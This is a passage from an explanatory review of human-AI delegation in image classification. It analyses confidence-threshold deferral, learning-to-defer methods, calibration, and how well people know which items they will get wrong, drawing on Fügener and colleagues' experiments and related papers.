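In the 2018 experiment, a simple rule that only compared the classifier's confidence in its best answer with a fixed cut-off gained 10.0 of the 12.9 points available. Whether such a rule works elsewhere depends on how the AI's confidence relates to its own mistakes and to the person's mistakes.

### The threshold rule step by step

For each photo, the network computes a raw number *z* for every one of its 1,000 classes. It then turns these into positive scores that add up to 1, using a formula called softmax:

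score of class *j* = exp(*z*ⱼ) / (sum of exp(*z*) over all classes)

Suppose there were only three classes and the raw numbers were 3 for "poodle", 2 for "husky" and 1 for "boxer". The scores would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network's answer would be "poodle", but its confidence of 0.67 is below the cut-off of 0.717, so the photo would go to the person. If the raw number for "poodle" had been 4, its score would have been 0.84 and the network would have kept the photo.

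Fügener and colleagues interpret the top score as the chance that the answer is correct. The formula doesn't guarantee this, so someone has to check it on photos with known labels. The rule also uses only people's average accuracy, so it doesn't account for whether a photo shows a teapot, which nearly everyone can recognise, or a rare breed of terrier.

### The ideal rule

Let *a* be the AI's chance of being right on a particular item and *h* the person's chance. If the AI keeps the item, the pair gets *a* correct answers from it on average, and if the AI hands it over, the pair gets *h*. The choice on one item doesn't affect the others, so the pair does best when every item goes to whoever has the higher chance:

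hand over if *h* > *a*

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves that this rule minimises the pair's errors. Asking a person may also take time or money. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) therefore includes a fixed penalty *c* for each handover, so an item should be handed over only if *h* − *a* is greater than *c*. It also shows that the loss from a wrong choice is the difference between *h* − *a* and *c*. When *c* is zero, choosing wrongly makes almost no difference on an item where the AI and the person are almost equally good.

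The threshold rule replaces *a* with the AI's top score and *h* with one number for all items. Jitkrittum and colleagues study chains of programs in which a small model passes difficult inputs to a larger one, but the mathematics is the same if the receiver is a person. They prove that a confidence threshold does as well as the ideal rule if the receiver is equally accurate on every item. This also holds under the looser condition that sorting the items by the AI's chance of being right gives the same order as sorting them by the AI's advantage over the receiver, but the best threshold may then differ from the receiver's average accuracy.

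People in the 2018 experiment were certainly not equally accurate on every photo. The looser condition seems to have held roughly, judging by these figures, which follow from the published results:

| | Photos the classifier kept (69 to 74) | Photos it handed over (26 to 31) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's accuracy | 98.6% | 15% to 29% |
| People's accuracy | about 77% | 54% to 61% |

People did worse on the photos the classifier handed over than on the others, but the classifier did far worse on them. The cut-off of 0.717 was based on the assumption that people would get 71.7% of these photos right, which was 10 to 18 points too high. A somewhat lower cut-off might have been slightly better, because the classifier would have kept a few photos that it classified correctly and some people got wrong.

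The rule can fail badly when the receiver is a specialist. Suppose the person knows dogs well but can't tell one bird from another, and the AI is unsure about both. Under the rule, the AI hands over both, although it would do better to keep the birds. Jitkrittum and colleagues found that confidence thresholds fell well short in such cases. The rule can also waste the person's time when a photo's official label is wrong. The AI may have low confidence and hand the photo over, but the person is no more likely to match the label.

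### Ranking the items and placing the cut-off

This rule uses the AI's confidence scores to decide which items it should hand over first and how many it should hand over. The ranking depends on the scores' discrimination, and the cutoff depends on their calibration.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure discrimination against a perfect ranking, in which every correct answer has a higher score than every wrong one. If an AI has accuracy *A* and keeps a share *c* of the items, the best possible accuracy on the items it keeps is

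1 if *c* is at most *A*, and *A*/*c* if *c* is larger

An AI that gets 77 photos out of 100 right could therefore keep up to 77 of them without a mistake. The classifier in the 2018 experiment kept about 70 and made one mistake, 1.4 percentage points below a perfect ranking. The rule worked mainly because the classifier was excellent at separating the photos it got right from those it got wrong.

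Calibration is a separate property. In the formal definition that Rabanser and Papernot use, confidence has to match accuracy at every score, not only on average:

P(answer is correct, given a score of *t*) = *t*, for every *t* from 0 to 1

Engineers often improve calibration after training by adjusting the scores. If the adjustment leaves the scores in the same order, it can't improve the choice of which items to hand over first. The two poodle photos above had scores of 0.67 and 0.84. A common adjustment called temperature scaling divides all the raw numbers by a constant. Dividing them by 2 changes the scores to 0.51 and 0.63. The first photo still has the lower score, so if the person has time for only one, they still get that one. But with a cut-off of 0.717, both photos now go to the person, whereas before only the first did.

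A cut-off based on the person's accuracy makes sense only if the AI's scores match how often its answers are correct, so the better set of scores is the one that matches more closely. An overconfident AI that gives scores of 0.9 to answers that are right 60% of the time would keep photos that it should hand to the person.

Rabanser and Papernot tested several ways of producing scores, using three networks and a standard set of small photos in 100 classes. Temperature scaling consistently improved calibration but hardly brought the ranking closer to perfect. It can change the order of photos slightly, because its effect on the top score also depends on the scores of the other classes. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks improved the ranking most. They also describe checking the ranking by training a second model to predict which of the classifier's answers are wrong.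 If it predicts them better than the classifier's own confidence does, a better ranking is possible.

The published figures show only that the 2018 classifier was calibrated on average, which is weak support for the specific cut-off of 0.717. Its scores could have been too high on difficult photos and too low on easy ones.

A designer who has test items with known answers, and responses to them from both the human and the AI, can set a confidence cut-off without calibrated scores by trying every value and keeping the one that gives the pair the highest accuracy. Xu and colleagues did this in steps of 0.01, after recalibrating GPT-5-mini's confidence. On deception-detection tasks, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, and neither recalibrating nor adjusting the cut-off could make up for that.

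### Other cut-offs and low-resolution photos

Fügener and colleagues recalculated the 2018 results with other cut-offs to see how much the exact value mattered. AI-led accuracy stayed above 84% for every cut-off from 0.65 to 0.81, a range they chose because a quarter of the people working alone scored 65% or lower and a quarter scored 81% or higher. An employer who misjudged the staff's average accuracy by several points would therefore have lowered the pair's accuracy by at most about three points.

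This is what we would expect from the ideal rule. If the scores are reasonably calibrated, the classifier and the average person are about equally likely to be right on a photo with a score of 0.7, so it matters little who gets it. The large gains came from photos that the classifier usually got wrong, and most of those presumably had scores well below 0.65.

In January 2021, Fügener and colleagues ran a harder test using low-resolution copies of the same 100 photos. The classifier's accuracy fell from 77% to 54%, and 150 people working alone averaged 48.1%. The researchers again combined the answers afterwards, this time with cut-offs from 0, where the classifier answers everything, to 1, where the person does. They report that the combination was more accurate than both the classifier alone and the people alone at every cut-off below 0.95. The best cut-off, 0.50, gave an accuracy of about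 63%, which was 9 points above the classifier's and 15 above the people's.

The researchers chose the 0.50 cut-off after seeing the results, which would normally make the rule look better than it is. Here it probably made little difference, because the original method, using people's average accuracy, would have given almost the same cut-off, 0.481.

The test is more informative about the classifier than about people. Crowd workers were less accurate in early 2021 even on clear photos, so their low score may be due more to carelessness than to the resolution. The classifier was tested on harder photos than the ones it had learned from. Rabanser and Papernot found that this kind of change usually makes the ranking worse. The more heavily they corrupted images, the less reliably confidence indicated which answers were right. They also found a large gap on tissue images from a hospital that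 had supplied none of the training data.

The low-resolution result fits this pattern. If the two parties' errors had been independent, perfectly dividing the photos between them would have raised accuracy to about 76%, 22 points above the classifier alone. The rule gained 9 of those points. The errors probably overlapped, so the possible gain was smaller than 22 points, but the rule still seems to have achieved a smaller share of it than the 78% it achieved with clear photos.

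### Why calibrated confidence cannot guarantee a gain

The rule worked in both experiments, but it is not guaranteed to work in a new one, even if everyone's confidence is perfectly calibrated. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove this for questions with two possible answers in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. They consider any fixed rule that takes each party's calibrated probability and produces a yes or a no. They call a rule "reliable" if it never does worse than the less accurate party in any situation. Although this is a modest requirement, they prove that only rules that essentially always follow the same party meet it.

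A small example shows what goes wrong. An AI and a person each decide whether 13 wildlife photos contain an animal:

| Number of photos | AI's answer and confidence | Person's answer and confidence | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | animal, 80% | animal, 80% | 7 animals |
| 3 | animal, 80% | empty, 67% | 1 animal, 2 empty |
| 3 | empty, 67% | animal, 80% | 1 animal, 2 empty |

The AI and the person are both perfectly calibrated. Each is 80% confident on ten photos and gets eight right, and 67% confident on three and gets two right. Alone, each would score 10 out of 13, or 77%.

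The threshold rule therefore uses a cut-off of 77%, and the AI hands over the three photos it is 67% confident about. It would have got two of them right, but the person gets only one. The pair scores 9, which is worse than either would have done alone. They would get the best score, 11, if the AI handed over the photos in the second row, which it is more confident about, and kept the rest.

Calibration doesn't prevent this because it describes average accuracy over all the items with the same score. The person is right on 80% of the photos she rates at 80%, but on only a third of those that the AI would hand over. Peng and colleagues explain that a party's confidence may no longer be accurate once we take the other party's prediction into account.

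The one exception is when a calibrated party gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, because it is then always right, whatever the other party thinks. A confidence of 95% isn't enough for this guarantee. Based on this exception, Peng and colleagues suggest an arrangement in which one party decides and the other steps in only to correct obvious errors.

The theorem doesn't directly cover the 2018 experiment, which had more than two classes. It also concerns the worst case, without estimating how often a situation like the one in the table occurs. That situation requires a person who is unusually bad at exactly the photos the AI is unsure about, but in 2018 people were much better than the classifier on those photos. The researchers could learn this only by comparing both parties' answers to the same photos. Peng and colleagues conclude that a guarantee needs either this kind of joint data or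 some reason to believe that the two parties' predictions are independent.

### Learning to defer

Learning to defer is a family of methods that use such joint data. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) traces the approach to a 2018 paper by Madras and colleagues, who objected that confidence thresholds ignore the person who receives the item. If the person does as badly as the AI on the items the AI is least sure of, it may be better to hand over other items.

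The system consists of a classifier, which labels the items, and a second function called a rejector, which chooses between the classifier and the person. Training tries to make the errors of the whole system as rare as possible:

system error = P(the AI keeps the item and is wrong) + P(the AI hands it over and the person is wrong)

Minimising this directly is too hard for ordinary training methods, which improve a network by many small adjustments, because a small adjustment usually doesn't change any answer. Mozannar and Sontag therefore use a smoother substitute. They add "hand over" to the list of classes, so that a network with 1,000 classes would have 1,001 outputs. For each training item, the penalty is

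−log(score of the correct class) − log(score of "hand over"), with the second term only if the person was right

Training pushes the network towards the correct label on every item, and on items the person got right, it also raises the score for handing over. Mozannar and Sontag prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, this leads to the ideal rule. Suppose that on some type of photo the best label has a 60% chance of being right and the person has an 80% chance. Ideal training would give the label a score of 0.6/1.8, or 0.33, and "hand over" a score of 0.8/1.8, or 0.44. The photo goes to the person because "hand over" has the higher score.

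A simpler approach is to train a classifier as usual, train another model to predict when the person will be right, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can fall short when the classifier can learn only simple patterns. In their example, the person is perfect on one large group of items. A simple classifier trained on all the items has to fit both that group and the rest, and it fits neither. A classifier trained together with the rejector can ignore the person's group and do well on the rest. The AI then specializes in the items it keeps, much like the agent that Greenwood and colleagues would build for the shopper.

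The drawback of learning to defer is that it needs a person's answer and the correct answer for every training item, while the threshold rule needs only one number about people. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, give the example of chest X-rays, where one radiologist might supply the human answer and three or more others might have to agree on the correct one. Because such data is expensive, they recommend simple linear models, which need fewer examples. They prove that even for these models, finding a good classifier and rejector together is computationally hard in the worst case, including when a perfect pair exists. They offer an exact method for moderately sized problems and a faster approximate method for larger ones. The exact method can also limit the share of items that the AI hands over, which matters when people have little time.

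Leitão and colleagues, most of whom worked at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, describe further obstacles in practice. Fraud analysts may review only the most difficult 5% of purchases. That leaves no human answers for the other 95%, and the reviewed purchases aren't typical of the rest. A company that already uses a confidence threshold therefore can't just train a new system on its records. Another obstacle is that a specialised AI has to handle purchases it never learned to judge if the analysts are suddenly unavailable. For the same reason, it can't give the analysts useful advice about the purchases it hands over.

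### Information that only the person has

More data doesn't help if the person's accuracy depends on something the system can't observe. According to *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026), the rejector's estimates of the person's chance of being right need only be fine-grained enough to separate the items on which the person is better from those on which the AI is better. The more specialised the person's skills are, the finer the estimates have to be. In the extreme case, a program that could predict the person's performance in such detail might hardly need the person.

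Suppose an AI reads one type of scan with 80% accuracy. A doctor is right 95% of the time about patients she has treated for years and 55% of the time about strangers, and half the scans come from each group. A rejector that receives only the scans can't separate the groups, so it compares the AI's 80% with the doctor's average of 75% and gives every scan to the AI. If the doctor took her own patients and the AI took the rest, accuracy would be 87.5%. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that even the best possible rejector loses accuracy in this way unless the information hidden from it never changes who is more likely to be right.

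Human-led delegation could have an advantage here, because the doctor knows which patients are hers, but she would still have to realise how much this affects her accuracy. In the 2018 experiment, the workers also had extra help. For each photo, they got a shortlist of ten possible classes with example pictures, while the classifier chose among all 1,000. But they had little chance to learn on which photos this made them more accurate than the classifier, because they saw neither its answers nor the correct ones.

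### Whether the AI delegates better than people

Fügener and colleagues conclude that the AI delegated better than people did. This correctly describes the results, but the AI started with an advantage. Each side had a figure for the other's average accuracy, and only the AI had a ready-made rule for using it.

The AI classifier also had far more practice, because its developers had trained it on a huge number of correctly labeled photos. This training is how its scores came to track its accuracy. The workers never learned which of their answers were right, so they couldn't find out how often they were right when they felt fairly sure.

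In their second study, Fügener and colleagues tested whether a rule would help people delegate. They advised one group to delegate every photo unless they were completely certain, a cut-off based on pre-tests of people's accuracy. This group reached 76.7%, compared with 74.8% for people without advice and 77.5% for a group whose uncertain photos went to the AI automatically. These scores are still about ten points below the 87.0% reached in 2018 when the AI delegated to people. The lack of a rule therefore seems to explain only a small part of the gap, and most of it probably comes from the quality of the confidence judgements. However, this compares two separate experiments, and it doesn't show whether people would judge their own answers better with the kind of training the classifier had.

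A fairer experiment would begin with several hundred practice photos. The person and the AI would both label them and rate their confidence on the same four-point scale, with the AI's scores grouped into four levels. People would see the correct answer each time. Both sides would then have the same summary of the practice round, showing how often each was right at each of its own confidence levels and how accurate the other was on the same photos. For each side, the researchers would choose the cut-off that gave the pair the highest accuracy in the practice round.

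The test would use new photos and at least three groups. In the first, people would see the summary and delegate as they saw fit. In the second, a program would apply the cut-off to people's confidence ratings and send the uncertain photos to the AI. In the third, the same program would apply the AI's cut-off to the AI's ratings, and people would label only the photos it sent them. If the second and third groups differed, the cause would have to be either how well each side's confidence identifies the photos the other should label, or how people work on the photos they receive. Having another set of people label every photo would separate those two explanations. The difference between the first and second groups would show how much accuracy people lose by not following a good rule.

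The researchers could also add a short caption that only the person can see to half of the photos. If Nalisnick and colleagues are right, the AI's rule would then miss some photos worth handing over, and people who knew how much the captions helped them could do better. This experiment would be expensive, since the original workers took almost an hour to get through 100 photos.

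## How well people know which items they will get wrong

The classifier in the 2018 experiment delegated well because its scores were low on nearly all the photos it got wrong. People have only a feeling of how sure they are. In a second study, Fügener and colleagues asked 453 new workers to rate that feeling for each of the same 100 photos, from 1 (uncertain) to 4 (certain).

### Three groups with the same photos

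The researchers wanted to know why workers in 2018 handed over the hardest photos no more often than moderately hard ones. They considered three explanations. Workers might not know which photos they would get wrong, might not have thought of a good rule for delegating, or might not want to give work to an AI.

To separate these, they randomly assigned the workers to three groups. In the free-choice group, workers could delegate any photo, as in 2018. Workers in the second group had the same choice but were advised to keep only the photos where they rated their certainty 4 and to delegate the rest. Workers in the third group could not choose. A program sent every photo rated 1 to 3 to the AI and counted the worker's answer only on photos rated 4, and the workers knew this before they started.

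The researchers chose this cut-off because, based on pre-tests, they expected people to be less accurate than the AI (77% on average) at ratings 1 to 3 and more accurate at rating 4.

| Group | Workers | Average accuracy | Average delegation rate | Median delegation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 150 | 74.8% | 13.1% | 8.0% |
| Rule explained | 157 | 76.7% | 34.2% | 33.0% |
| Rule enforced | 146 | 77.5% | 33.5% | 31.5% |

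The rule increased delegation far more than it improved accuracy. In the first version of the work, Fügener and colleagues reported that both groups with a rule delegated significantly more than the free-choice group (*p* < .001), with no detectable difference between the two (*p* = .750). The only significant difference in accuracy was the 2.7 points between the enforced rule and free choice, and it was barely significant (*p* = .048). The 1.9-point gain from explaining the rule could easily be due to chance (*p* = .207), as could the small difference between explaining and enforcing it (*p* = .761).

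The free-choice group scored significantly below the AI's 77% (*p* = .010). The other two groups matched the AI but didn't beat it.

Enforcing the rule sent about 20 more photos per worker to the AI than free choice did, but produced fewer than three extra correct answers per worker. If nothing else changed, the AI was only about 13 percentage points more accurate on those photos than the workers would have been.

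### The argument from felt certainty

Fügener and colleagues conclude that people delegated badly because they lacked metaknowledge. They start from the premise that people delegated in line with how certain they felt. In every group, photos with lower average certainty went to the AI more often. This pattern supports the premise only in the two groups that had a choice, because the program produced it in the enforced group. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) offers some support from three other tasks, involving grammar, travel and questions about pictures. The more strongly participants believed that the AI would be right, the more likely they were to delegate to it.

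The other premise is that felt certainty followed real difficulty on easy photos but not on hard ones. The researchers measured difficulty and split the photos as before. For the 59 easy photos, the line for the free-choice group was

average certainty = 0.383 + 3.524 × accuracy

and for the 41 hard photos it was

average certainty = 2.716 + 0.249 × accuracy

Among the easy photos, average certainty rose from about 2.9 for those that 70% of people got right to 3.9 for those that everyone got right. Among the hard photos, it hardly rose, from 2.7 for those that 10% of people got right to 2.9 for those that 60% got right.

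If people delegate based on how certain they feel, and that feeling is a poor guide to their accuracy on hard photos, they will hand over the wrong hard photos however willing they are to delegate. In the first version of the work, the researchers wrote, "Humans did not know what they did not know". Learning the rule didn't fix this, so they reject the lack of a rule as the main cause. They also reject reluctance to use the AI, because workers delegated much more once they had the rule.

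The argument is broadly sound, but its conclusion is too strong. Certainty did predict accuracy. On the photos that the free-choice group kept, accuracy rose from 43% at the lowest certainty rating to 87% at the highest. If people knew nothing about their own errors, accuracy would have been the same at every rating. Much of the rise may come from telling easy photos from hard ones, an ability nobody disputes. Some may come from differences between workers, if careful people were both more accurate and more inclined to choose 4.

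The claim about hard photos rests on averages for 41 photos. The standard error of the slope is 0.384, so the true slope could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 1.0. That range rules out a slope close to the one for easy photos, but people may still have had a modest sense of which hard photos were hardest, and the slope was slightly positive in all three groups.

The delegation rates also suggest that people sort hard photos poorly, but they don't show that people can't sort them at all. The fitted line for the group that had the rule explained predicts that about 63% of workers would hand over a photo that one person in ten can label, and 51% would hand over one that six in ten can label. With perfect self-knowledge, the figures would be 90% and 40%. Fügener and colleagues call the pattern random because the slope of −0.23 isn't significant, but the true slope could be as steep as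 −0.6. In the first version, which classed 40 photos as hard instead of 41, the slope was −0.34 and close to significant.

### Photos that fool people

The lines average over everyone who saw a photo, whereas metaknowledge is one person's knowledge of which photos they will get wrong. A photo that 20% of people label correctly might be so unclear that most people guess, and know they are guessing. It might instead show a rare terrier that nearly everyone mistakes for a common one, and those people feel as sure as if they were right.

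In *Subjective Confidence in Perceptual Judgments*, Koriat (2011) found this second situation in a simpler task. He showed 39 psychology students 40 pairs of line drawings and asked which line in each pair was longer and how confident they were. He had chosen the pairs so that some would mislead most people. On the 32 pairs that most students got right, students were more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones (the average within-student correlation between confidence and accuracy was +.32). On the eight pairs that most got wrong, they were more confident in their wrong answers (−.25).

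Koriat proposes that people can't directly tell whether they are right. They consider the item in several ways, and the more consistently they arrive at the same answer, the more confident they feel. Their confidence is a good guide to accuracy as long as the answer that comes most readily is correct. Because different people tend to notice the same things, they feel more confident in answers that others also choose. Across the 40 pairs, average confidence had a correlation of .83 with the share of students who agreed on an answer, whether or not it was right.

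If photos work in the same way, a set of hard photos will include some where people rightly doubt their answers and some where they are sure but wrong, so average certainty needn't fall as accuracy does. That would produce roughly the flat line that Fügener and colleagues found. It would also explain why the rule helped so little, since a rule based on certainty can't catch a wrong answer that someone feels sure of. This is only a plausible reading, because Koriat's students chose between two answers and the workers chose among ten. One could test it by checking whether the wrong answers on each hard photo cluster on one class, and whether certainty is higher when they do.

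### Overconfidence on hard questions

Fügener and colleagues connect their result to older research showing that people misjudge their certainty on difficult questions. They cite Pulford and Colman's *Overconfidence* (1997), in which 150 students each answered 20 questions from the board game Trivial Pursuit, typically ones like what flavour Grand Marnier is (orange). Each student got only hard, only medium or only easy questions, and rated their confidence in every answer from 0% to 100%.

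| Questions | Average confidence | Average accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 28.5% | 21.0% | +7.5 points |
| Medium | 48.0% | 57.5% | −9.5 points |
| Easy | 67.6% | 79.0% | −11.4 points |

Students were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on the rest, a pattern psychologists call the hard–easy effect. The effect concerns calibration, or how closely confidence matches accuracy, but choosing which items to delegate depends mainly on discrimination, the ability to tell which items one will get wrong. In the table, confidence falls steadily as the questions get harder, so a student who delegated everything below 40% confidence would have delegated many more hard questions than easy ones. Confidence was also closest to accuracy on the hard questions, where students were overconfident by 13 to 18 points in the first ten questions but not in the last ten.

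The experiment therefore only weakly supports the idea that people can't tell hard items from very hard ones. It also can't show how well one person sorts items of mixed difficulty, because nobody saw such a mixture.

The hard–easy effect may be partly a product of how researchers measure it. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, point out that the confidence scale for a two-answer question usually starts at 50%. Careless ratings can therefore only push average confidence above accuracy when people are right half the time, and only below it when they are right every time. Researchers also calculate overconfidence by subtracting accuracy from confidence, so when people score unusually badly on a set of questions by chance, the questions look harder and the people look more overconfident. When Juslin and colleagues allowed for these two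 problems in a review of earlier studies, the effect almost disappeared.

The review covered questions with two possible answers, not open questions like those from Trivial Pursuit. But even on open questions, a student who is right 21% of the time has more room to overestimate that figure than to underestimate it. The criticism applies less strongly to the photo experiment, because its difficulty measure and certainty ratings came from different people, so chance errors in one couldn't carry over into the other.

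### How the AI did on the photos people doubted

A rule that delegates doubtful photos helps only if the AI is good at them. The published averages allow a rough estimate of how good it was. Under the enforced rule, people kept 66.5% of the photos, all rated 4. Suppose they were right on 87% of these, as the free-choice group was at that rating. The AI must then account for the rest of the group's 77.5% accuracy:

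AI's accuracy on the photos it received = (0.775 − 0.665 × 0.87) / 0.335 = 0.59

The AI was right on 77% of all photos, but by this estimate on only about 59% of those that people doubted. If it had been right on 77% of the doubted photos too, the group would have scored about 84%. This suggests that photos people find doubtful are often hard for the AI too.

The estimate is uncertain because the 87% comes from another group. Workers under the enforced rule could keep a photo only by rating it 4, and some seem to have given that rating without being certain. On a photo that 40% of people can label, their average rating was about 3.2, compared with 2.8 in both other groups. Fügener and colleagues suggest misreporting as a possible explanation. If workers did inflate their ratings, they would have been right on fewer than 87% of the photos they kept, and the AI would have done better on the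 others than the estimate implies. The last column of this table shows how many of the delegated photos people would have got right themselves, assuming their overall accuracy was 71.7%, the same as that of the people who worked alone in 2018.

| If people were right on this share of the photos they kept | The AI was right on this share of those it received | People would have been right on this share of the same photos |
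|---|---|---|
| 87% | 59% | 41% |
| 83% | 67% | 49% |
| 80% | 73% | 55% |
| 78% | 77% | 59% |

The 2018 figures help to judge which row is closer to the truth. They imply that the AI was right on about 64% of the photos that people got wrong and 82% of those that people got right. In the first row, people would have been right on 41% of the delegated photos, so the AI should have been right on about 72% of them, well above 59%. Either people tend to doubt themselves on photos that are especially hard for the AI, or inflated ratings have distorted the estimate. If people were right on only 80% of the photos they kept, the same calculation predicts 74% for the AI, close to the 73% in the table. The true figure is probably between 59% and the low seventies.

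Studies that directly compare which items people and machines find difficult point towards the upper end. *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models* (2025) found no clear correlation between people's uncertainty and that of image classifiers. In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023), human accuracy was only mildly correlated with machine confidence, and people did better than the machines where the machines were unsure.

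The overlap looks stronger with language models. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, Xu and colleagues found that unaided workers were right only 28.4% of the time, compared with 37.7% for the model. On the full set, workers scored between 44% and 50%, depending on whether individual or majority answers are counted. The model's confidence, like people's, was a poor guide to which answers were wrong, since it was distributed in much the same way over right and wrong answers.

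People were worse than the classifier at choosing which photos to delegate, so overlap alone can't explain why they delegated worse. In every row of the table, the AI is 17 or 18 points more accurate on the delegated photos than people would have been. The receiver's advantage was about twice as large when the classifier delegated in 2018, although the people who received its photos were no more accurate on them than the AI seems to have been here. The advantage was larger because the classifier gave away mostly photos it would have got wrong, while people gave away many they could have labelled correctly themselves, at least 41% by these estimates. People were also wrong on at least one in eight of the photos they said they were certain about, whereas the classifier kept almost none of its mistakes.

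This comparison across experiments supports the researchers' main conclusion better than the flat line does. People had some metaknowledge, but much less than the classifier. Part of the shortfall also comes from the rule, which assigned photos rated 3 to the AI because people got 68% of them right and the AI averaged 77% overall. If the AI got less than 68% of those photos right, people should have kept them. A better rule would compare human and AI accuracy at each rating.

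### When people seem to judge themselves well

Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, took a more favourable view of people's self-knowledge. They asked 132 Mechanical Turk workers to sort 256 photos into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair. Visual noise distorted most of the photos to varying degrees. Workers could see the AI's suggestions, shaded to show its confidence, for three quarters of the photos. They also rated their own confidence as low, medium or high, and saw the correct answer after every photo.

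The researchers used three versions of the AI, one less accurate than people, one about equal and one better. Workers did better with any version than without AI, and their accuracy came close to the ceiling. When workers had low confidence, they did much better than they would have by always accepting the AI's answer. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues take this to mean that the AI was weak on the same photos. That fits the lower estimate in the previous table, but noise makes a photo harder for both people and the AI, so some overlap was bound to appear.

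The paper offers three reasons why its workers did better than people in earlier studies, who often relied too much or too little on AI advice. People are experts at recognising everyday objects, so they know how good they are at it. Having to rate their confidence made the workers think about each decision. Seeing the correct answers taught them when to trust the AI.

Not all of these can explain the contrast with Fügener and colleagues, whose workers also rated their certainty on every photo and still delegated poorly. Seeing the correct answers doesn't seem to be enough either, because delegation didn't improve when Fügener and colleagues later tried this. The kind of expertise required is a more likely explanation. Anyone can see when a photo is too noisy to make out, but someone who mistakes the breed of a terrier in a clear photo has no such sign that they are wrong.

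Tejeda Lemus and colleagues also studied advice rather than delegation. Their workers could check each suggestion against the photo, which takes less self-knowledge than delegating. The good results are therefore only indirect evidence that people know which photos they will get wrong.

In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) used a formula to combine answers that people and classifiers had given separately to noisy photos in the same 16 categories. Pairing a person with a machine improved accuracy, but ignoring their confidence worked just as well (*p* = .77), so a pair can evidently do well on such photos without using either member's knowledge of their own errors. The researchers attributed the lack of difference to the classifiers, which gave high confidence scores to most of their answers.

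Confidence mattered more in the same team's neuroscience study. Experts and language models read two versions of a study's abstract, one with altered results, and had to pick the real one. The models were slightly more accurate overall, but the experts were more often right when they felt more confident. Adding an expert always improved a team of models when the formula used confidence, but not reliably when it didn't. The formula without confidence left out the models' confidence as well as the experts', so the comparison can't show how much of the benefit came from the experts' self-knowledge.

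## Why people hand over too few items, and what changes that

Poor self-knowledge better explains why people hand over the wrong photos than why they hand over so few. In the 2018 experiment, people working alone got about 28 of the 100 photos wrong, and the AI got about 18 of those right. A worker with perfect judgment would have handed over at least those 18. When Fügener and colleagues let workers choose, the average number handed over was usually 13 or fewer.

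| Experiment | Workers who could delegate | Average delegation rate | Median | Middle half of workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | 154 | about 12.5% | – | – |
| Early feedback experiment, no feedback | 150 | 19% | 12% | 6% to 24% |
| Early feedback experiment, feedback | 144 | 20% | 14% | 4% to 28% |
| Second study, free choice | 150 | 13.1% | 8% | 1% to 20% |
| January 2021, low-resolution photos | 148 | 7.6% | – | – |
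| February 2021, no feedback | 149 | 12.0% | 1% | 0% to 12% |
| February 2021, feedback | 141 | 12.4% | 1% | 0% to 15.5% |

The 2018 figure is estimated from the lines that the researchers fitted to easy and hard photos. The early feedback experiment, which had 604 workers, comes from the first version of the work and has the highest rates in the table. These workers had labelled 50 photos without help before the button appeared, so they may have been tired or had a better idea of how hard the task was.

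A few heavy users pull up the average delegation rates. In February 2021, half the workers handed over at most one photo in 100, and at least a quarter handed over none. In the group without feedback, the quarter who delegated most must have done at least 70% of the delegating. An average delegation rate of 12% therefore greatly understates how much the typical worker under-delegated.

Some of the handovers may have been random clicks. The delegation button was one of eleven options, so a worker who clicked at random would have delegated about 9% of the photos. A few workers in early 2021 probably did something like this, since the lowest score was 7%.

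### Too few photos or the wrong ones

People can lose accuracy by handing over too few photos or by choosing the wrong ones. One way to separate the two is to work out what would happen if people handed over the same number of photos at random. If *d* is the delegation rate, then

accuracy with random delegation = (1 − *d*) × people's accuracy alone + *d* × AI's accuracy alone

If the free-choice group in the second study had handed over the same number of items at random, its expected score would have been 0.869 × 71.7% + 0.131 × 77.0% = 72.4%. The group scored 74.8%, so its choices were better than random.

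| Experiment | People alone | AI alone | Delegation rate | Accuracy with random delegation | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | 71.7% | 77.0% | about 12.5% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Second study, free choice | 71.7% (borrowed) | 77.0% | 13.1% | 72.4% | 74.8% |
| Second study, rule explained | 71.7% (borrowed) | 77.0% | 34.2% | 73.5% | 76.7% |
| Second study, rule enforced | 71.7% (borrowed) | 77.0% | 33.5% | 73.5% | 77.5% |
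| Early feedback experiment, no feedback | 71.1% | about 77% | 18.7% | 72.2% | 76.5% |
| January 2021, low-resolution photos | 48.1% | 54% | 7.6% | 48.5% | 51.2% |

The second study had no group working without the AI, so its three rows use people's accuracy from the 2018 experiment. If the new workers were better at the task, the figures for random delegation are too low. But random delegation could explain the free-choice result only if these workers would have averaged 74.5% alone, and the enforced-rule result only if they would have averaged 77.8%. The researchers assigned workers to the groups at random, so the same solo accuracy would have to fit both results.

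The other rows use people from the same experiment. The early feedback experiment gives the clearest result, a gain of 5.4 points compared with about one expected from random delegation. In August 2018 and January 2021, the margin over random delegation is small enough to be due to chance.

Handing over more photos would not have helped much unless people also chose better. In the second study, the rule of delegating doubtful photos raised delegation to about a third but recovered only two or three of the 15 points between the free-choice group's accuracy and the ceiling. Better choices could have recovered far more without any extra handovers. If every photo this group handed over had been one that only the AI could label, its accuracy could have reached 84.8%.

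In February 2021, by contrast, the main problem was that workers delegated too few photos. Workers without feedback averaged 53.4%, but would have scored 77% if they had delegated all 100 photos. They would also have earned about $1.20 more, in an experiment where the average pay was $4.92.

### Reluctance or misjudgment
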